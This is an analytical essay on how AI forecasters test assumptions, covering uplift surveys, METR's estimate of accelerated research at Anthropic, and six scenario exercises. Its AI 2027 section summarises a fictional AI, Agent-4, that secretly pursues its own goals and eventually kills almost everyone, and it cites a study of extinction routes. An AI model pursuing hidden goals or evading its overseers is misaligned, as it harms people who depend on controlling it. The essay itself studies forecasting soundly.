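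Kokotajlo estimated in August that the coding speed that AI adds doubles every five months. Regularly surveying the same programmers could test this. They should report an uplift of about 3.3 in February 2027 if the estimate is right, and about 2.5 if the doubling time is 11 months. A forecaster could commit now to rejecting the estimate if the reported uplift is below 2.9. An 11-month doubling time would move the simple uplift model's date for an Automated Coder from May 2028 to about July 2030.

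A survey that is often off by half a point can't reliably distinguish 3.3 from 2.5. By August 2027 the two predictions would be 6.3 and 3.1, far enough apart for even a poor survey to distinguish. But if Kokotajlo is right, an Automated Coder would then be only nine months away. Anyone who needs a year to prepare has to act on the earlier, less reliable reading and accept some false alarms.

### Better and worse triggers

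Sarma and colleagues suggest that government planners revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI comes late if AI systems can either complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research.

The software trigger is the better of the two, because an outside tester can choose the projects, time people on them and then run the AI. It still needs numbers, perhaps "METR measures a time horizon of at least 80 hours at an 80 percent success rate before the end of 2027". It should also be paired with the assumption it tests, for example that AI will stay unreliable on long tasks into the 2030s. If the trigger were met, a forecaster who relied on that assumption would need another reason to expect a late date.

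The 50 percent trigger leaves open what to count. Greenblatt estimates that AI had written more than 70 percent of Anthropic's code by October 2025, most of it of low value. On that estimate, the company had already passed 50 percent by lines of code but may have been far below it by value. Outsiders also can't see how much work the companies have automated. Sarma and colleagues accept that the leading developers are best placed to track automation, and that competition may make them reluctant to share what they find.

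Anthropic sets a more careful threshold in its own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. The first condition is fairly easy to check because the baseline and the multiple are clear, but the second requires a judgement about causes.

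People have read this signpost differently. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. METR published the review almost four months after that date.

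### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has publicly tested its own forecasts this way. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example of this kind of check. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June. It was at that level in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace.

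OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5 percent, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted.

Combining the multipliers by category gave between 58 and 66 percent, which the forecasters summarised as about 65 percent. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, which they considered a worse indicator. Preliminary figures in July 2026 raised the headline figure to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent. Small changes in this figure call for caution, since the choice of average alone can move it by 20 points.

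The time horizon prediction got two grades. Progress was at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times when measured against the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The group had not recorded its prediction clearly enough for the data alone to show whether the assumption about time horizons was holding.

AI's contribution to software research was behind pace more because the forecasters' starting value was too high than because growth was slow. They later lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so their figure for the end of 2025 was about what they had first assumed for the start of the story.

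An average over all the predictions also doesn't show which assumption is failing. Valuation and uplift count towards the same 65 percent, but the speed of takeoff in *AI 2027* depends heavily on uplift and hardly at all on what investors think OpenAI is worth. In August the group judged that events were somewhat behind the scenario. The average gave little sign that in November the group would estimate that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

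### The April revision

Between the two gradings, the group's forecasts moved earlier. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It gave four main reasons:

- METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements.
- The data now included Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
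- Both forecasters thought the time horizon was doubling faster. Their earlier median was 5.5 months, and the new ones were 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first three reasons are responses to measurements. The fourth is an impression of one model, and it changed a number that nobody can measure yet from three years to one. If growth is exponential, that change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each, out of a total move of about 18 months. Kokotajlo's model assumes faster growth than that, so the real effect was probably smaller.

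Opus 4.6 may well have justified the change, but nobody wrote down in January what a model would have to do for the requirement to drop to one year, so a reader can't tell whether a less impressive model would have raised it to five years.

### What METR estimated at Anthropic

The biggest surprise came in November 2026, when METR published its investigation of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They were not paid, but Anthropic let them use its models for free.

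METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the noise in one analysis. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

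METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration never happened.

The scores don't show how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR called its guess of about 80 percent substantially uncertain, and thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the attribution. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it.

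The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is close to what you get by taking progress at 1.9 times the old rate, a gain of 0.9, and adding 80 percent of that gain to 1. With the 1.4 estimate, the same share gives about 1.3. With the 1.9 estimate and a share of one half, the result is about 1.45. METR or its critics consider each of these inputs reasonable, and the forecast depends on which are right.

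Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models METR saw rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. The choice matters because a forecast would extend a faster rate of progress into the future, but not a one-off jump.

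Acceleration by itself is also a poor signpost for AI automating research, because other things cause it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's scores might come from an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain. An observer who was watching only for faster progress would have seen it in April, for a reason that had little to do with AI automating research.

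### The November revision

The August version of the AI Futures Model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4 percent chance, even on Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and colleagues left the model and its parameter ranges unchanged, used Monte Carlo filtering to keep only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and made several simpler forecasts alongside:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
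|---|---|
| Model runs matching a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for the automation of research tasks continue their trend | late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |

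In August Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50 percent chance before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The filtered result needs care because the surviving runs come from the edge of the model's range, where the forecasters had thought least about whether the combinations of values made sense. Filtering also can't change the model's structure. If the speed-up came from something the model leaves out, the surviving runs reach 1.7 for the wrong reason, which makes their later dates unreliable.

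Filtering on METR's figure also treats the figure as true. Suppose a forecaster gave a real 1.7-fold speed-up a 4 percent chance, and assumes that METR would certainly detect a real one but had a 10 percent chance of reporting one when there was none. After reading the report, the forecaster should put the chance that the speed-up is real at about 29 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent should now be at about 71 percent. A forecaster who moves all the way to METR's number is therefore also deciding that the model behind the 4 percent was wrong, and ought to say how.

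The group examined changes to the parameters and the model, called its analysis highly preliminary, and listed its top candidate explanations without reaching a strong conclusion. That is better than quickly picking one explanation, but the dates still depend on a model that its makers know is wrong somewhere.

### Which assumption failed

A surprise shows that at least one assumption was wrong, but often several different changes would explain it equally well. In the simple uplift model, Kokotajlo's August values predict a coding uplift of 2.5 in November 2026. Suppose a staff survey had found 5. (This number is invented.) Three explanations fit exactly:

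| Explanation | Date of Automated Coder | Survey result in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift was already 3.6 in August | October 2027 | 7.1 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 1.5 months, not five | February 2027 | 17 |
| Staff overstate the speed that AI adds by a factor of 2.6 | May 2028 | 7.1 |

The dates are up to 15 months apart. Another survey would show whether the doubling time was wrong, but distinguishing a higher starting uplift from steady exaggeration takes a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment. Experiments can also become unreliable. METR (2026) found that its own had, partly because some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure.

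Lifland and colleagues also required AI to have been speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, which ruled out some of the most extreme explanations. The filtered model's dates became later, because the runs that passed only the November test tended to have faster growth.

The real surprise had at least as many possible causes. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to conclude that at least one stage is stronger than they thought. Davidson mostly raises the estimate for the first. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to raise the estimate for the third instead, and conclude that AI progress was easier than it looked.

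Davidson therefore became much more inclined to expect earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion. He thinks the evidence counts against the strongest claims that scarce computing power holds research back, because progress roughly doubled without hitting that limit. He also thinks the limit could still appear later.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) proposes that more computing power for experiments is a cause of the acceleration, one that the three stages make easy to miss. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computing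 power is counted.

Cotra reasons that if AI doubled overall progress, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, because training computation contributes to progress too. By the same formula, if software improves 2.5 times as fast and computing power for experiments has only followed its old trend, research labour must be 5.3 times as productive. If computing power for experiments is also 2.5 times above its trend, labour need only be 2.5 times as productive. That is the coding uplift Kokotajlo's August values predict for November, so in that case his uplift numbers may have been about right and the forecast of computing power wrong.

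Cotra estimates a labour uplift of around 10, weighting labour and computing power about equally and allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The agreement is some support for a high uplift, but the poll answers could be exaggerated, and the formula assumes that computing power didn't jump. Anthropic's figures for research computing could resolve much of this uncertainty.

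When an event surprises a forecaster, the easiest explanation to adopt is usually one the model already has a slider for. Raising the present uplift on the AI Futures Project's website takes a few seconds, while adding a link from uplift to purchases of computing power means rewriting the model. The website also has no slider for the possibility that METR was wrong. One protection is to write down what each explanation predicts for the next observation, including explanations that would take work to model. Another is to check whether the new value would have been believable before the surprise. A doubling time of 1.5 months fits the invented survey, but it is shorter than even the uncorrected figure of about two months from Anthropic's staff surveys.

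Even a large surprise can leave some assumptions untested. METR studied the automation of AI research at one company. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings provide no evidence about whether an AI that surpasses human AI researchers would soon match experts in other fields, yet the November forecast of AI able to do all white-collar work depends on that step. The findings therefore give people who expected the step to be slow no reason to change their minds.

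Evidence from other companies points the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that AI completes there. At 80 percent success, extrapolations of METR's time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. METR's estimate and Naam's comparison can both be right, because the first covers well-specified tasks and the second covers messy ones. A forecaster who expects AI to take over research has to decide which kind of task limits that takeover, preferably before the next figures come out.

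## Which AI scenario exercises use these methods

Six exercises from 2025 and 2026 show which of these methods people use in practice:

- *AI 2027* is a story with two endings. Its makers also published supplements on timelines and takeoff.
- The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that British officials can use to test policies.
- The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank known as CFG, published five scenarios with alternative endings in 2025.
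- Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate three futures for the American economy. The Anthropic Institute published the paper.
- Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that discussed two scenarios.
- appliedAI's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, from a German institute, gives probabilities for three speeds of progress over three years.

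The comparison leaves out the OECD's AI scenarios and *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the makers of *AI 2027*, so it can't show how common each method is overall. In the tables, "none found" means not found in the main published documents, though the people involved may have done the work. The first table covers how each group chose and checked its assumptions.

| Exercise | Assumptions listed | How the driving ones were chosen | Consistency check | Disagreement elicited |
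|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Partly, in the supplements | Judgement, over repeated drafts | About 25 tabletop exercises and over 100 reviewers | Prizes for rival scenarios |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties and a list of limitations | Experts judged importance and uncertainty | Yes, for the 2023 set | Workshops and peer review |
| CFG | 25 parameters, nine kept | Relevance to decisions, then causal independence | Yes, by pairs and triplets | 20 experts commented on drafts |
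| Korinek and colleagues | Every parameter, with its source | Built into the model | The model's equations | Survey of 10,980 US adults |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Yes, in an appendix | Organisers fixed capability and varied diffusion | None found | Group discussions |
| appliedAI | Fixed conditions and four drivers | Uncertain, influential and observable | None found | Cites experts' published views |

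The second table covers how each group tested its assumptions, before or after publication.

| Exercise | One-at-a-time tests | Global sensitivity analysis | Rival structures compared | Signposts | Later grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A few, in the timelines model | None found | Two versions of the timelines model | Dated predictions | Yes |
| Government Office for Science | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found, but revised in 2026 |
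| CFG | By judgement | None found | None found | Yearly figures for two measures | None found |
| Korinek and colleagues | Two parameters | None found | None found | Measurable parameters, no thresholds | Too early |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Diffusion, by discussion | None found | None found | Suggested indicators, no thresholds | None found |
| appliedAI | By judgement | None found | None found | Eight triggers | None found |

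All six groups wrote down at least some assumptions, but none seems to have varied all of them together and worked out how much each contributed to the result. Four of the six could not have done this because they had no model to run.

### Combining factors into scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, first built its scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They picked five factors that were highly important and highly uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team used morphological analysis to test each outcome against every other and discarded the implausible combinations. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

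The 2026 edition kept these factors and added a sixth by separating AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI. The six are capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. A six-axis chart shows each scenario's score from 1 to 5 on every factor. Six factors with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, but the Government Office for Science gives counts only for the 2023 filter, so a reader can't tell which combinations it considered for the 2026 edition.

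The charts show how two scenarios differ but not which difference matters. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability but differ on the other five scores, including distribution (3 in Slow Burn and 5 in Open Frontier), security (4 and 2) and adoption (1 and about 3). AI causes more disruption in Open Frontier, but that could be due to widely available models, weaker security or greater use. Changing one Slow Burn score at a time to its Open Frontier value would take only five more short scenarios and would help separate these causes.

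Comparing the five scenarios also can't test the assumptions they share. All five deliberately leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies. Even the lowest capability score describes AI substantially better than that of 2026, so no scenario shows what happens if progress stops. The office does acknowledge in its list of limitations that the scenarios generally assume people use more capable AI more widely, and it warns that laws, habits or high costs could prevent this.

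CFG published more of its reasoning. It began with 25 parameters, each defined as something that either happens or doesn't. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can speed up AI research and development as a whole at least threefold. The team kept nine parameters that could change important decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. It also gave reasons for leaving out 13 others. It considered public backlash too far "upstream" because backlash acts mainly through other parameters, such as the chance of an international treaty. It considered job losses too far "downstream" because they follow largely from what AI can do.

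Nine yes-or-no parameters allow 512 combinations. CFG describes four rules for discarding some of them. One excludes an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, so the nine parameters are not really independent. Together, the four rules leave 210 combinations. The team used judgement to group these into about ten stories, so the grouping probably had more influence than the rules on which futures readers would see.

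Two of the rules remove more than they seem to. The first removes worlds without a treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. CFG treats these conditions as contradictory, which they are only if the front-runner is American. The rule therefore also removes the worlds in which a Chinese company has a clear lead. The second removes worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. CFG says these worlds are plausible but less relevant to policy. Someone who reads only the stories could easily conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster.

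While grouping the stories, the team asked whether changing one parameter in a story would alter its meaning for decision-makers, and merged versions that differed only slightly. This is one-at-a-time analysis without a model. Like the model-based method, it can miss two parameters that matter only in combination.

Disagreement among the experts changed CFG's set of scenarios. CFG had first assumed that a state-backed race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers expected a long, wary standoff, so it wrote both endings. CFG also estimated the largest training run and the degree of research automation for each scenario in each year. These estimates could serve as signposts, though CFG warns that the trends matter more than any single figure.

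### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appears to test a single decision. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, is a few months ahead of its rivals. In autumn 2027, researchers find evidence that Agent-4, the AI that does most of the company's research, is pursuing its own goals. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it at full speed. In the "race" ending, they do so because they fear losing their lead over China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they restrict Agent-4, bring in outside safety researchers and build successors that people can understand and control.

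The two endings differ in more than the decision, however. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They were looking for a route to a good ending rather than working out what a vote to slow down would most likely cause. The slowdown ending also depends on the safety researchers succeeding within months and the American lead surviving the delay. A third ending, in which the committee slows down but the safety work fails, would show how much the vote achieves without that success.

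The writers tested the scenario mainly on people. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which players play the roles of companies and governments, informed it, and more than 100 people gave feedback. Such exercises are good at finding moves a writer has overlooked, but poor at measuring the effect of one assumption, because nobody can run the same game twice with the same players and change only one thing.

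*AI 2027* is the only one of the six exercises whose makers have publicly graded it against events. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million more than a year before ChatGPT, though the team says it also got many things wrong. The numbers behind *AI 2027*, published in 2025, have also received plenty of scrutiny, mostly from outsiders such as titotal, who examined its timelines model.

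### An economic model with three settings

Korinek and colleagues are the only group whose scenarios come directly from equations. In their model, AI takes over or assists a growing share of cognitive (office and professional) work. Displaced workers look for other jobs, and the model calculates output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Seven quantities define each scenario: the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use AI for those tasks, the productivity gain, the share of uses that replace workers, the number of new tasks for people, and two measures of how easily displaced workers find jobs. The paper lists the source or basis of every value and marks those that are assumptions. It does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

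In the "modest" scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and in the "extreme" one it is 32 percent higher. All seven quantities change between the two, so the published results don't show which ones are responsible. For total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, a reader can find out. Leaving out AI's small effect on the discovery of new ideas, the paper's equations give

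gain = 1 / (1 − 0.6 × m × d × (1 − e^(−a/2)))² − 1

Here m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is the share of those tasks done with AI, and a is the log productivity gain on each. The table swaps one value at a time, as in the comparison of Stern and Nordhaus.

| Value swapped for the other scenario's | Modest value | Extreme value | Starting from modest (0.7%) | Starting from extreme (13.0%) |
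|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected, m | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Share done with AI, d | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Productivity gain, a | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6% | 5.2% |

Changing any one value in the modest scenario to its extreme value never raises the gain above 2 percent. Changing any one value in the extreme scenario back removes about eight or nine of the 13 points. The three quantities multiply, so anyone who rejects one of the extreme values should expect a much smaller gain. How widely people use AI matters slightly more than the other two quantities in both directions, partly because the scenarios vary it the most.

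Korinek and colleagues ran one-at-a-time tests on two other parameters that are the same in all three scenarios. The elasticity of capital supply measures how easily the economy adds machines, buildings and computers, and wage rigidity measures how slowly pay in cognitive work adjusts. The table shows how much changing each parameter alters the extreme scenario.

| Result in 2030, extreme scenario | Capital very hard to add | Capital very easy to add | Fully flexible pay | Very rigid pay |
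|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | +21% | +43% | +37% | +29% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | −9% | +30% | +2% | +12% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | not reported | not reported | 2.6% | 24.0% |

Capital supply can determine whether the average worker gains or loses. Wage rigidity affects output much less, but it largely determines whether cognitive workers lose their jobs or take a pay cut. Someone who compared only the three headline scenarios would miss both parameters.

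The two tables of tests vary these parameters separately. A footnote reports a run that combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's values for job replacement, new tasks and job switching, and with capital that is hard to add. Output then rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what output would have been without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. The paper uses this case to show that AI can make an economy richer while leaving workers worse off, though finding so stark a case required combining unfavourable values.

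Of the 10,980 American adults who took part in the survey, 3,259 answered all five questions needed to set the model's inputs, and the researchers ran the model on each person's answers. The median implied output gain was 8.6 percent, and half of the implied gains fell between 3 and 19 percent. This works like a Monte Carlo simulation in which the draws come from real people's answers, so it preserves any correlations between their beliefs.

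The paper's results don't show which belief causes most of the spread, but the main source is probably disagreement about how much time AI saves. The formula multiplies three quantities, and the middle half of answers covers an elevenfold range for the productivity gain but only about a threefold range for each of the other two. This is useful to know because researchers can measure time savings now.

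### Holding one factor still

The organisers of the December 2025 IMF workshop had both scenarios assume that AI would match human experts within five years, so that participants would not argue about the timing. The heads of leading AI companies give this timetable, which is much faster than economists' median forecasts. In the "baseline" scenario, regulation, public resistance and infrastructure shortages slow the spread of AI. In the "runaway" scenario, it spreads fast with little to stop it. Barhoumi and colleagues describe how about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts, split into six groups, discussed each scenario first without new policies and then with governments responding.

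Holding capability fixed helps people think through the consequences of adoption, but it can't show that adoption matters more than capability. The note concludes that the speed of diffusion, and not capability alone, will shape the economic outcome, and that the speed and breadth of adoption were the main source of uncertainty across the scenarios. Adoption was bound to be the main source once capability could not vary. Korinek and colleagues' formula gives a fairer comparison, in which the two matter about equally.

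Diffusion also combines several assumptions. The baseline scenario includes strict licensing rules, strong job protection, public hostility and a loss of confidence among investors in 2027. If a group expected less financial risk in that world, any of these could be the reason. This was not a serious fault, because the organisers wanted to generate ideas, but a finance ministry using the note to decide what to monitor would need to separate the assumptions.

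appliedAI does the reverse. Its three projections differ only in how fast AI improves over 36 months, with adoption and regulation left for a later stage of the analysis. It gives a plateau a 5 percent chance, a continuation of the recent pace 50 percent, and acceleration 45 percent. Four drivers decide between them: new architectures and training methods, the autonomy of AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. To qualify, a driver had to be highly uncertain, affect the speed of progress, and give observable signals. Those criteria closely match load-bearing, vulnerable and signpost in Assumption-Based Planning.

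The supply of computing power didn't qualify, on the grounds that companies have already made most of the decisions that will determine it within three years. That is reasonable for new data centres, but a company can move existing chips from serving customers to running experiments, and Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

appliedAI weights the four drivers roughly equally, by judgement, and calls the automation of AI research the "swing factor" between continued and accelerated progress. It has no formula, so a reader who doubts one piece of evidence can't work out how far the 45 percent should fall. Much of the evidence for automation is that Claude Code writes about 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Greenblatt's estimate that most AI-written code was of low value suggests a discount, but nobody can say how large.

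The best feature of appliedAI's exercise is its eight triggers for revising the probabilities. They include a METR time horizon above 24 hours, which would raise the chance of acceleration, and a government halt to frontier development, which would raise the chance of a plateau. appliedAI promises to review the evidence within two weeks of a trigger and to publish any change of more than five percentage points.

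The triggers give the direction of a change but not its size, which makes it easier to explain away an inconvenient event. Another trigger is documented evidence of AI substantially improving AI, and METR's November estimate for Anthropic probably meets it. The institute's monitoring data also need some care, because one table gives the best score on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, as 74.3 percent and another gives it as 57.1 percent.

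### Why the groups chose different drivers

The six exercises disagree about which assumptions drive the future of AI. The IMF's organisers built both scenarios around adoption. CFG dropped adoption because it saw it as a consequence of other factors, and appliedAI left it out of its projections. CFG also left out a sudden takeoff, on the grounds that its main effect would be to raise the chance of misaligned AI, while in *AI 2027* the speed of takeoff determines almost everything that follows.

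Much of this comes from the questions they asked. An economist studying unemployment in 2030 has to consider how fast companies adopt AI, while someone worried about losing control of AI may not. The drivers would be easier to compare if each group named one measurable outcome. Korinek and colleagues come closest to doing this. The Government Office for Science says that its six factors are the most influential in "shaping the future of AI", which is too vague an outcome for anyone to check the claim.

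### RAND's assessment

Sarma and colleagues judged in a 2026 RAND report that the infrastructure for forecasting AI is immature. Forecasters have too few resolved forecasts to learn how accurate they are. Benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and AI developers can train on them, accidentally or deliberately. Outsiders cannot continuously track what the newest models can do, and hardly anyone independently checks the models that influence policy.

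The report recommends that independent teams challenge the core assumptions of influential forecasting models, run transparent sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with events as they happen, so that these models get the scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models receive. The tables above support the recommendation on sensitivity analysis, since even the best-documented of the six exercises tested only two parameters, one at a time.

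Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Anthropic's economic scenarios don't meet that standard, because Anthropic's own institute published them. The scenarios paper states that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's, and a public tool lets anyone change the inputs, which makes the calculations easy to check. But readers still have reason to ask why the scenarios leave out catastrophic risks and financial crises, an omission the paper acknowledges.

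GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting of the RAND report, while researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised. The companies that make these models are among the subjects of the forecasts, so using the models is in some tension with the call for independence. This probably matters little for the judgement about infrastructure, which readers can check against published forecasts.

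### The case against ranking

Several of these groups would say they never set out to rank assumptions. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot remove deep uncertainty, and that scenarios help officials find policies that work in several futures. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy, but also hoped to start a debate and notice connections they would otherwise have missed.

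A ranking can also do harm if the numbers behind it are invented. The scores on the six-axis charts are judgements about stories. Sobol indices calculated from them would look like a discovery about AI but would only describe how the writers assigned scores. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are more cautious in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause extinction or permanent loss of human control. They say that they assign no calibrated scores and estimate no probability of extinction. They do discuss which assumptions matter most, but without scores any answer has to rest on argument.

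They break each route to catastrophe into a chain of steps: an initial failure, its spread, and the failure of intervention and recovery. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Blocking one essential step would reduce the risk from that route, though other routes might remain. Much like Dewar's test, this method identifies load-bearing assumptions without using numbers, but it doesn't show which assumption is most likely to fail.

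The defence is strongest for the IMF's scenario exercise, which took one day of a two-day workshop and aimed to produce ideas. It is weaker for the Government Office for Science, because choosing the "most influential" uncertainties already ranks them, and departments across government use the results. It is weakest for appliedAI, because giving probabilities encourages readers to act on them. All three could improve without a model by publishing the individual scores behind their choice of factors and the factors they rejected, as CFG did for 13 of its own. They could also add one scenario that reverses an assumption shared by all the others. For the Government Office for Science, that would be a future in which AI in 2030 is no better than it was in 2026.
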